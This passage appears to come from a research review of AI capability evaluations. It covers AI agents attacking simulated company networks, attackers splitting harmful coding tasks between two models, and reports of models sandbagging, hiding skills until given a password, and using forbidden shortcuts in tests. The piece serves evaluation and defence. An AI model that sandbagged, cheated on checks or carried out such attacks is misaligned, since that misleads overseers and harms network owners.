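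What a tool does seems to matter more than how the agent calls it. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* found that, in chemistry and materials science, the choice of agent framework had little effect on success, while the fit between the tools and the task had a large effect.

### Newer models and defended networks

A toolkit can become unnecessary as models improve. In Anthropic's tests on the Equifax replica, Sonnet 3.5 with a terminal never found the target network and gave up. With the Incalmo toolkit, it copied data from all 48 databases. The later Sonnet 4.5 had only a terminal and standard tools, but it recognised a published flaw, wrote a working exploit from memory and got data out in two of five trials. On five of the nine networks in this comparison, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. Schneier wrote in *AIs Are Getting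 Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* that the improvement was faster than expected.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on eight MHBench networks, giving it standard tools and an hour per network but not Incalmo. The model captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag on four networks. The scores aren't directly comparable with Incalmo's because the time limits and measures of success differ, but they show that a model released less than a year after Sonnet 4 could do much of this work without a purpose-built toolkit.

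Helper agents made less difference to Opus 4.6. On a separate network of 15 machines, it captured 14 of 27 flags both alone and when it could start other agents to work in parallel. When the agents could also talk to each other, the total rose to 19, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues disallowed the extra five because the agent had looked up published solutions. These are the best results from small numbers of runs, so they don't rule out a benefit from teamwork. But a copy of a model has the same skill gaps as the original, so delegating to it adds labour without adding a missing skill.

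All the flaws in MHBench were publicly known, so the results don't show that a toolkit can make up for an agent's inability to find new ones. In its account of an earlier version of Incalmo, Anthropic also acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these test scenarios in mind. An attacker would need to add other tools for real networks.

The Incalmo tests also had no one defending the networks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders to two MHBench networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. Without defenders, the attacker captured 6 flags on the smaller network and 20 on the larger. It captured none when every machine had its own defender or when one defender controlled all the machines. The defenders stopped the attacker partly by making the servers unreachable, which a company couldn't do for long to servers it needs. A single defender on one web server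 was much less effective. On the smaller network, the attacker got in through a second server with the same flaw and still captured four of the six flags.

### Two models that each fail alone

The helper can also be another model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied what happens when an attacker divides a task between models with different strengths. The models they tested are long out of date, but the design is still useful because it includes a formal definition of the problem.

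The attacker has a set of models, M, and a test, r, which gives 1 if an output has the harmful property the attacker wants and 0 if it doesn't. On turn n, the attacker looks at all earlier prompts and outputs, then picks a model mₙ from M and a prompt xₙ. The model returns the output oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). The attacker wins if r(oₙ) = 1, and loses after N turns without a win. If M contains only one model, this is an ordinary misuse test. The attacker can still win when M contains two models that each pass the misuse test alone.

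The definition would be trivial if the attacker could write the harmful output unaided, since they could then ask any model to copy it. Jones and colleagues therefore assume a limited attacker, who in their experiments must choose one strategy in advance and apply it automatically to every task.

In each of the main experiment's 300 tasks, the attacker wanted code that did a legitimate job but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with public weights, usually complied but succeeded only 2% of the time. When the attacker used Claude for the demanding but harmless part and Llama for the rest, the success rate was 43%.

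To check whether dividing a task into parts helps a model even without a partner, Jones and colleagues had each model do both parts itself. Llama's success rate rose only to 3% and Claude's stayed at zero, so the large gain came from combining the models.

Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, another weaker model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 13B succeeded only 4% of the time with the same partner, apparently because it couldn't reliably do even the easier part of the job. A partner can supply a missing skill, but the weaker model must still be able to use what it receives.

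The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, because having experts mark all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without AI help. Claude 3 Opus also wrote the programming questions, so they may not resemble real projects. If GPT-4 overrated polished code, its judgments would have favoured the combination, which started from Claude's work. Such errors seem unlikely to explain the whole rise from 3% to 43%, but the experiment measured only outputs, and someone would have to use a flawed program before it could do damage.

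*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that a stronger model's harmless answers can make a weaker model better at harmful tasks. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) finds that "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do, can be harmful together even when each is harmless alone. It estimates the total risk with the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − r)^N, where N is the number of possible chains of add-ons and r is the average chance that a chain leads to harm.

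N grows quickly. With 20 add-ons there are 380 ordered pairs, and if each had a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the formula would give a total risk of about 32%. There are 6,840 ordered chains of three, and at the same chance per chain the total risk would be close to 100%. Real chains share components, so their risks aren't independent, and longer chains may be less likely to work. The formula is useful mainly for showing why approving each add-on separately can miss most of the risk.

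### Biology tasks with and without code

A model can score low on a biology agent task because it doesn't know the science or because it can't operate the software. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces DISSECT, a benchmark designed to distinguish these causes. Its nine biosecurity tasks include two matched pairs. Both tasks in a pair test the same scientific content, but only one requires the model to write and run code.

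Some models scored near the maximum when the task involved no programming and near zero when it did. The models' ranking, including which one looked best at biology, could also depend on whether the task involved programming. With only two pairs, these results are preliminary, as the paper acknowledges, and don't show how common such large drops in score are.

They do show what an evaluator could get wrong. Suppose a model scores 90% on a version of a test that requires no code and 10% on a version that does. An evaluator who runs only the version with code could wrongly conclude that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. A person who can program could still take the knowledge from the model and write the code, or ask a better programming model to write it. The 10% fairly measures what the model can do alone, but is a poor guide to what it could do with such help. For an agent working without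 help, the 90% overstates the danger.

DISSECT also found a third reason for low scores, which was refusal. Some models refused a task when they had a tool interface but answered it without one. An evaluator who counts refusals as wrong answers would mistake a safeguard for an inability, and an attacker might be able to get around the safeguard. On tasks that mostly needed reasoning, the code tools sometimes made results worse. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore have to test it both with and without tools.

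In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much specialist biology software adds to current models. They gave 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, 30 tasks that involved designing hazardous changes to proteins. They scored the designs against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make anything dangerous. A score of zero means a design is no riskier than the average measured variant, and each additional point is one standard deviation.

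Without tools, the models averaged 0.36. With six specialist tools and up to four rounds of revision, they averaged 0.48, and the share of designs in the riskiest tenth of measured variants rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. These changes are modest, but the effect on a single task could be very large. On one task, the designs from GPT-5.6 Terra went from outranking 12% of the measured variants to outranking 99%. An attacker cares about one particular task, so the average may be the wrong figure to use.

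The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tools, because the models with tools also had more chances to revise. Wang and colleagues tried giving models extra rounds without tools, but the results were too noisy to separate the two effects. A design on a computer is also only one step towards a weapon. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), another test of how well agents use protein design software, scores each stage of the work separately, which makes it easier to see where an agent fails and what kind of help would make a difference.

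### Is the model dangerous, or the tool?

When a model succeeds only with a tool that contains the missing skill, it's unclear what we can conclude about the model. Incalmo's programs find and run the exploits. All ten models that used Incalmo succeeded on at least six of the ten networks, so the choice of model made fairly little difference. In the extreme case, if a program could carry out an entire attack on its own, any model able to start it would look dangerous.

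But Incalmo's models did contribute to its results. Singer and colleagues also tested Caldera, an automated attack tool that has over 1,000 actions and uses no language model, and it made little progress. In one Incalmo run, the model broke into a server that was a dead end, then tried another and found the passwords it needed. A more direct test would run Incalmo's own programs with a simple fixed planner in place of the model. If that worked as often, almost all of the danger would come from the tool.

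There may be no good way to divide the credit between the two models in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Removing Claude from the pair reduces the success rate from 43% to 3%, a loss of about 39 points before rounding. Removing Llama reduces it to zero, a loss of about 43 points. The two losses add up to 82 points, nearly twice the pair's success rate, because the attack hardly ever worked without both models. In that sense, each model was almost entirely responsible for the success.

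A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what attackers could do after the release that they can't do already. That doesn't require working out how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from its tools. If a toolkit is public, as Incalmo is, attackers will have it, so the developer should test the new model with it. A low score from the model alone then matters little. The developer should also test older models with the same toolkit, because a new model that does no better than they do adds little risk, even if it breaks into many networks.

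If a toolkit is private, controlling access to it may prevent more harm than restricting every model that could use it. Its makers should test it with weak models as well as strong ones before they release it. Test results go out of date when new tools appear, even if the model hasn't changed, so Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing for as long as a model is in use. Those later tests may come too late for a model with public weights, since its developer can't take back downloaded copies.

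Testing every combination would be expensive. Singer and colleagues estimated that running nine attack systems with ten models on all 40 networks could cost $270,000 and take 937 days if the runs were sequential. Evaluators have to choose which combinations to test, and the strongest public toolkit is a reasonable place to start. The choice of toolkit may matter less as models improve. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the five systems scored between 27% and 39% on web tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5.

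A model's dependence on a tool is only temporarily reassuring, because later models may acquire the skill themselves. Sonnet 3.5 needed Incalmo to steal data from the Equifax replica, but Sonnet 4.5 sometimes succeeded without it. A model's score with a good toolkit can therefore give early warning of what later models might do without one.

Evaluators also need to check what the help consisted of, because the score alone doesn't show whether the same help would work in a real attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which web search raised an agent's score on security challenges from 12.6% to 24.1%, but several of the flags came from published solutions. A real target has no published solution, so those flags are weak evidence about real attacks. A search that finds a public exploit for a common program, however, would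 also help against any real target that still has the flaw.

Milner and colleagues examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models and found that the models had demonstrated an exploit for only 62–87% of the flags they captured, depending on the benchmark. Simple checks, such as searching the logs for suspicious commands, couldn't reliably separate these flags from the rest. The same command could be honest analysis in one run and a lucky discovery in another, so the researchers had to consider the whole sequence of actions.

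### The researchers supplied the substitute

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the helper and gave it to the model. The instructions for Incalmo described what the toolkit could do and how to call it. Jones and colleagues decided in advance how to divide the work between the two models. Experiments designed this way show that an agent can reach an outcome when given the right help, but not that it would notice what it lacked, look for help and obtain it.

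In a joint testing exercise in 2025, testers removed basic tools, such as the one for running Python code, from agents working on capture-the-flag challenges. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that performance fell only slightly because the agents generally found simple workarounds, though one model struggled without its command-line tool. The agents also used more tokens and made more errors. They found the substitutes themselves, but these were readily available, and the report recommends more disruptive removals in future.

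*OpenSage* (2026) lets an agent create its own helper agents and write its own tools, so it doesn't have to find existing ones. On 300 software security tasks, the agent did worse when the researchers replaced its tool system with a plain terminal. The researchers had designed the system to encourage tool building, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would think to build tools unprompted.

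The size of this gap depends on who the attacker is. Let q be the chance that the attacker gets a toolkit as good as Incalmo. If we treat the shares of networks in the main experiment as rough probabilities, the attacker's chance of success is 0.925q + 0.075(1 − q). A person who has already downloaded the toolkit has q = 1 and succeeds about 93% of the time. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of finding and using it succeeds 16% of the time. People who attack real networks routinely use ready-made tools, so their q is often high. For an agent acting on its own, q has to be measured in test runs where nobody gives it the toolkit.

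## Experiments that raise the compute limit or improve elicitation

An agent can also make up for a missing skill by working for longer. To measure this, researchers raise the token budget while keeping the model and its tools the same. This lets the model use more "test-time compute", which is the computation it uses while working on a task.

To keep tests affordable, evaluators limit how much compute an agent can use. Until late 2025, raising the limit seldom helped much, because agents lost track of their work or got stuck. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular then tried much larger budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed.

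### How scores change with the budget

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results on a suite of 71 narrow cyber tasks, which are capture-the-flag challenges. Models solved about 8% of them, or about six tasks, only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some needed 50 million. An evaluator who stopped before 10 million tokens would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

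AISI also estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase in tokens raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every three months, though the two figures cover different periods.

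The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in the suite. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this task takes an expert about 12 hours, and that only six tasks take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so the suite is too easy to show where such a model starts to fail.

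A fixed token budget limits agents most on long tasks. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the time a person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. As a rough guide, an agent needs thousands of tokens for something a person can do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. (These round figures rise faster than AISI's fitted relationship, in which a task that takes a person 60 times as long requires about 18 to 60 times as many tokens.) A fixed budget therefore usually allows a full attempt at short tasks but not at long ones, which tend to be closer to a real attack.

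### How to measure a capability curve

Since the score depends on the budget, AISI recommends reporting a capability curve, which shows how performance changes as the budget grows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build one. The team ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, software and expert knowledge, and also used AISI's existing results from cyber tests.

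The researchers made three simple changes to the usual set-up. They set a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. When the record of earlier work grew too long, the model replaced part of it with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, although an attempt ended early if it kept giving the same one. The researchers told the model whether each answer was correct in half of the attempts, and only that they had saved the answer in the rest.

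For each attempt i, let sᵢ be 1 if any of the answers was correct and 0 otherwise, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens used by the time of the first correct answer. The curve shows the share of attempts with sᵢ = 1 and κᵢ ≤ t at each token budget t. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task, succeeds after 1, 4 and 20 million tokens, and fails twice. Its curve rises to 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 20 million. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget, if the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

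If the score is still rising when the token budget runs out, the final score is only a lower limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured this by taking the difference between the scores at half the budget and at the full budget, then converting it into points per tenfold increase in tokens. A rise from 60% to 63% over the last doubling is about 10 points per tenfold increase. They counted anything below 1 point as a plateau. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, none of the ten models had reached a plateau at 50 million tokens.

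On the other benchmarks, the gain from exceeding the usual budget varied widely.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
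| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because evaluators already allow large budgets for these tests, so most of the benefit of extra tokens comes before the usual limit. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems.

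### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker can use a compute budget serially, on one long attempt in which the agent explores and corrects its mistakes, or in parallel, on many short attempts that each start from scratch. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget would also cover 25 short attempts. If these were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one succeeded, compared with 30% for the single long attempt.

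But the 5% could be an average over very different tasks. If the model always solves the same one task in twenty with 2 million tokens and never solves the others, 25 attempts of that length at every task still solve only one in twenty, and only longer attempts can solve the rest.

McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short attempts with one long attempt that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only answers questions, the ten short attempts solved 61% of the tasks and the long attempt solved 42%. The difference was much smaller on tasks where the agent works in an environment that keeps its files and progress. On FrontierMath, which is one of these, the short attempts solved 65% of the problems and the long attempt solved 63%, and the short attempts moved ahead only when the total budget was close to the maximum. With three of the newest models,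 the short attempts at FrontierMath did worse than the long one, so newer models seem better at carrying progress forward within a single attempt.

In these figures, a task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts is correct. An attacker benefits only if they can tell which one is correct. This is usually easy when breaking into a computer but much harder when comparing ten pieces of technical advice.

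Letting an agent work longer has diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It used the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning, to compare each system with itself at different budgets. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because when one set of attempts is ten times as large as another, the larger set contains the best answer 10 times out of 11. The agents kept improving as the budget grew, but their rate of improvement peaked and then declined.

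### What a success costs

A persistent agent is a practical threat only if someone can afford to run it. Irregular proposed measuring affordability by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a narrow cyber task cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

AISI found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Almost every attempt fails on a very small budget, which makes each success expensive, and on a very large budget much of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who only wants successes would do best with the budget at which the cost per success is lowest.

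An attacker who wants one particular target may have to pay more. If each attempt in AISI's hypothetical example uses its whole token budget and 50 million tokens cost $10, the short attempts cost 40 cents each, or $8 per success, and the long ones cost about $33 per success. A criminal with thousands of possible victims would choose short attempts and take whichever victims turned out to be easy, but someone set on a single well-protected company might get nothing from them.

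High success rates are expensive because each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, raising the success rate from 30% to 50% takes four doublings, or 16 times the tokens. But buying tokens requires no expertise, whereas building a toolkit like Incalmo requires knowing what to put in it. An unskilled person with money can therefore use persistence more easily than many other substitutes, and persistence gets cheaper as token prices fall.

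Cost per success leaves out the risk of getting caught. It is also undefined when every attempt fails, so it can't show whether an attack is impossible or would cost more than the evaluator spent.

### Where extra effort made little difference

HealthBench is the clearest counterexample. It scores a model's answers in medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. Every model's score plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing about 600 times as many added only 0.3 points.

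According to AISI, extra effort helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model can't check a medical answer this way. McFadyen and colleagues found that models on HealthBench often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Letting the models give several answers raised the score when the researchers counted the best one, but a real user wouldn't know which to choose.

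The two feedback conditions support this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer again raised its success rate by 25 points when researchers told it whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 points when they didn't. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where the agent can run code to test its ideas, this feedback made no significant difference.

Persistence is likely to be a better substitute for skill in hacking than in biology. A hacking agent gets feedback directly from the target, such as whether a stolen password works. In laboratory work, feedback comes from experiments, which take time and materials however many tokens the agent uses. HealthBench is weak evidence for the claim about biology, since it involves no experiments and the plateau could be partly due to the simple scaffold or the automated grader.

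*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of offensive challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of defensive investigations. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best defensive score while spending less than some of its competitors. If this held for other defensive tasks, cheaper tokens would help attackers more than defenders, but one defensive benchmark is not enough to establish that.

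### AISI's simulated networks

The narrow tasks each test a small part of an attack. To test whole attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must plan and carry out a long series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%. The larger budget made up for some, but not most, of the difference in ability between models. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed 1.7 steps of the company attack on average, and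 Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, so the last ten steps contained more than half of the work. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

Later models soon completed both ranges. A version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but ten attempts per model are too few to show that GPT-5.5 was worse at it. AISI now estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model has completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who had kept to a 10-million-token limit would have reported that no model could carry out the attack.

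On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers added stronger security controls and, unlike in The Last Ones, didn't plant a route for the agent to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

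The successful runs were long but inexpensive. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve the range, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. Researchers had to supply a toolkit in the Incalmo experiments, but the Astra models, working without internet access, made some of the tools they needed.

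GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caveat that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Other evidence does point to a real difference in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less at the same price per token.

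### What the ranges leave out

In July 2026, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents lost no points for setting off alerts. These conditions favour persistence over skill, because a thousand failed logins only use up tokens. On a real network, they might lock the account or bring in the security team.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though it did not give them any login details. The results therefore show that the models could take over a fairly well-secured network from a partial foothold, but not that they could break in from outside without anyone noticing.

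The ranges also make some attacks harder than they are in reality. They contain no real people, so an agent can't get a password by deceiving an employee. Without internet access, it can't buy stolen passwords, download a new exploit or hire help. An agent that is poor at exploits but good at deception would look harmless in Zero Energy. Connecting the tests to the internet isn't a simple fix, because in July 2026 AISI detected data leaving one of its testing systems during a run with internet access.

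Persistence already matters on real networks. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that AI was increasing attackers' speed, scale and persistence (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It added that the attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses.

### Better prompts, scaffolds and training

The token budget is only one part of elicitation. Clearer prompts, better scaffolds and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) can also raise a score without giving the model much new knowledge.

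In one procedure from 2024, evaluators first use the logs of failed runs to sort failures by how easy they are to fix. Some failures are spurious. For example, the agent might refuse the task, get a format wrong, or submit an unchecked answer with most of its tokens unused. Evaluators correct these wherever they occur, including in the final test. Others look like real limits, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to fix those on practice tasks, but count any that remain in the final test as failures. There are also trade-offs, where a change that helps with one task harms another. For instance, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens.

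Under the procedure, giving up too early counts as a spurious failure, so evaluators should instil persistence in the agent before they measure anything. But the procedure takes the token budget as given, and the AISI results show that the choice of budget can matter as much as fixing the agent's habits.

A scaffold can change which models look dangerous. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. Restricting only Mythos would have done little to stop an attacker who had that scaffold.

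McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout so that they could compare models and benchmarks fairly. They regard their results as a lower limit on what the models can do, because the same models might perform better with a scaffold designed for a particular task.

### When elicitation puts an upper limit on risk

A test score is a lower limit on what a model can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines how a developer might establish an upper limit. The developer would replace the person or model of concern with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, so that if the stand-in can't cause the harm, the original can't either.

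When the concern is human attackers, a red team stands in for them, and the budget experiments imply that it needs as many tokens as those attackers could afford. If an agent does most of the work, tokens are a form of labour, so a red team that stops at 2.5 million tokens can't represent a criminal who can afford 50 million. Both amounts are cheap, so the developer has little excuse for choosing the smaller one.

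When the concern is the model's own behaviour, the stand-in is another version of the model, and the developer has to show that this version isn't underperforming. One of Redwood's two arguments for this relies on prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to follow every instruction without refusing. The developer lists the reasons it might underperform, such as an aversion to harm, a habit of imitating people, or sandbagging. Training for helpfulness should remove any behaviour that also shows up during that training. An aversion to harm probably would show up if the training includes some dangerous tasks. Sandbagging might not if the model does it only on the most important tests, so the developer needs separate evidence that this is unlikely.

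The other argument relies on fine-tuning the model on dangerous tasks. It works if the model underperforms during training as well as in the test, the training penalises this, and the penalty removes the behaviour. Each condition can fail. For example, suppose a developer trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model underperforms only on secretly cooperating with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training won't penalise the underperformance.

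Redwood worries that training can penalize inhuman strategies. Developers often fine-tune a model to copy human demonstrations, but the model's best strategy may be quite different from a person's, like the constant score-checking of the agents on RE-Bench. The fine-tuning could then make the model *worse* at the task, and the developer would take its lower score as an upper limit on how dangerous it is.

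Persistence is one such strategy. A human expert wouldn't spend the time to demonstrate ten thousand slightly different attempts. Reinforcement learning rewards results instead of imitation, so it lets a model discover strategies like this. The range of possible strategies may still be too large to search, and a model could conceal some by not trying them.

Developers can test their elicitation methods on models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide a skill until they receive a password. If a method recovers the skill without the password, it would probably work on some natural cases too. But other models might hide skills in different ways, and nobody can run this test on a skill that no one has observed. Redwood concludes that whether elicitation works is a messy empirical question. In the budget experiments, many curves are still rising, so their final scores aren't upper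 limits.

### More of the same skill, or a substitute for it

A larger budget can raise a score because the agent uses the tested skill more fully or because it finds a way to succeed without it, and the capability curve looks the same in both cases. Suppose an agent opens a locked file after spending 20 million tokens. It may have worked out the flaw in the lock, in which case the extra budget revealed a skill that a shorter test had missed. Or it may have guessed passwords until one worked.

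Breaking the gain down by task helps a little to show whether the agent is using a different skill. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish a model's reach (which tasks it can solve in at least two separate attempts), its reliability on those tasks and the number of tokens it needs. They found that newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability. This distinction would also be useful for comparing token budgets. If more tokens make an agent more reliable at tasks it could already solve, it is probably using the same skill. If they allow it to solve new tasks, it could be using the same skill or a different one.

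The newest models sometimes did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. Blind guessing can't explain this, because later guesses are no more likely to be right than earlier ones. The models must have been using something they had gained earlier in the attempt. It could have been a better understanding of the problem, but it could also have been a tool they had built or a password they had found.

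Only the record of what the agent did can show whether it used the tested skill to reach a flag. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one AISI study sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden actions instead of the intended route. Flags obtained this way raise the success rate without showing the skill the task was meant to test. The Zero Energy results are better evidence of skill, because AISI observed the models forming and testing hypotheses and there was no intended route for them to avoid.

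A more direct experiment would limit how many times an agent can act on the target, but not how long it can think. An agent that had worked out the flaw would still succeed, while one that relied on guessing would mostly fail.

A developer who wants to know whether an attack is possible can count both an agent that needs two tries and one that needs ten thousand as dangerous. The difference matters a great deal to a defender, because account lockouts and alerts can stop the second agent but offer little protection against the first.

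## Trials of AI help for novices in biology

A person has to carry out biology experiments, so how much danger a chatbot adds depends on what people can do with its advice. Researchers test this by giving people the chatbot and measuring how well they perform.

### How an uplift trial works

In a typical uplift trial in biology, one group can use an AI system and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. The researchers assign people to the groups at random, so any difference in talent or experience between the groups is due to chance. They also define the end point (the result that counts as success) in advance, and often register it publicly so that they can't switch to a more favorable one later.

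People in the control group can watch videos, read papers and learn from their mistakes, so the trial measures only what the AI adds to these substitutes. A finding of no uplift can therefore mean that the task is too hard for novices even with AI, or that it's easy enough for them to manage without it. To tell which, readers need the success rates of both groups as well as the difference between them.

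The early trials tested planning and knowledge. In 2024, the research institute RAND and OpenAI each gave people tasks related to biological attacks, with and without a language model, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists these and later trials. One of the listed trials, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, reported an uplift ratio of 2.53. Laboratory trials were few and very small. One at Anthropic had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. A pilot with ten participants found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to be conclusive.

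### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

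The five tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Three formed the core series of steps: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA.

Participants got safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

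Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's end point, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also gives the success rates for each task.

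| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

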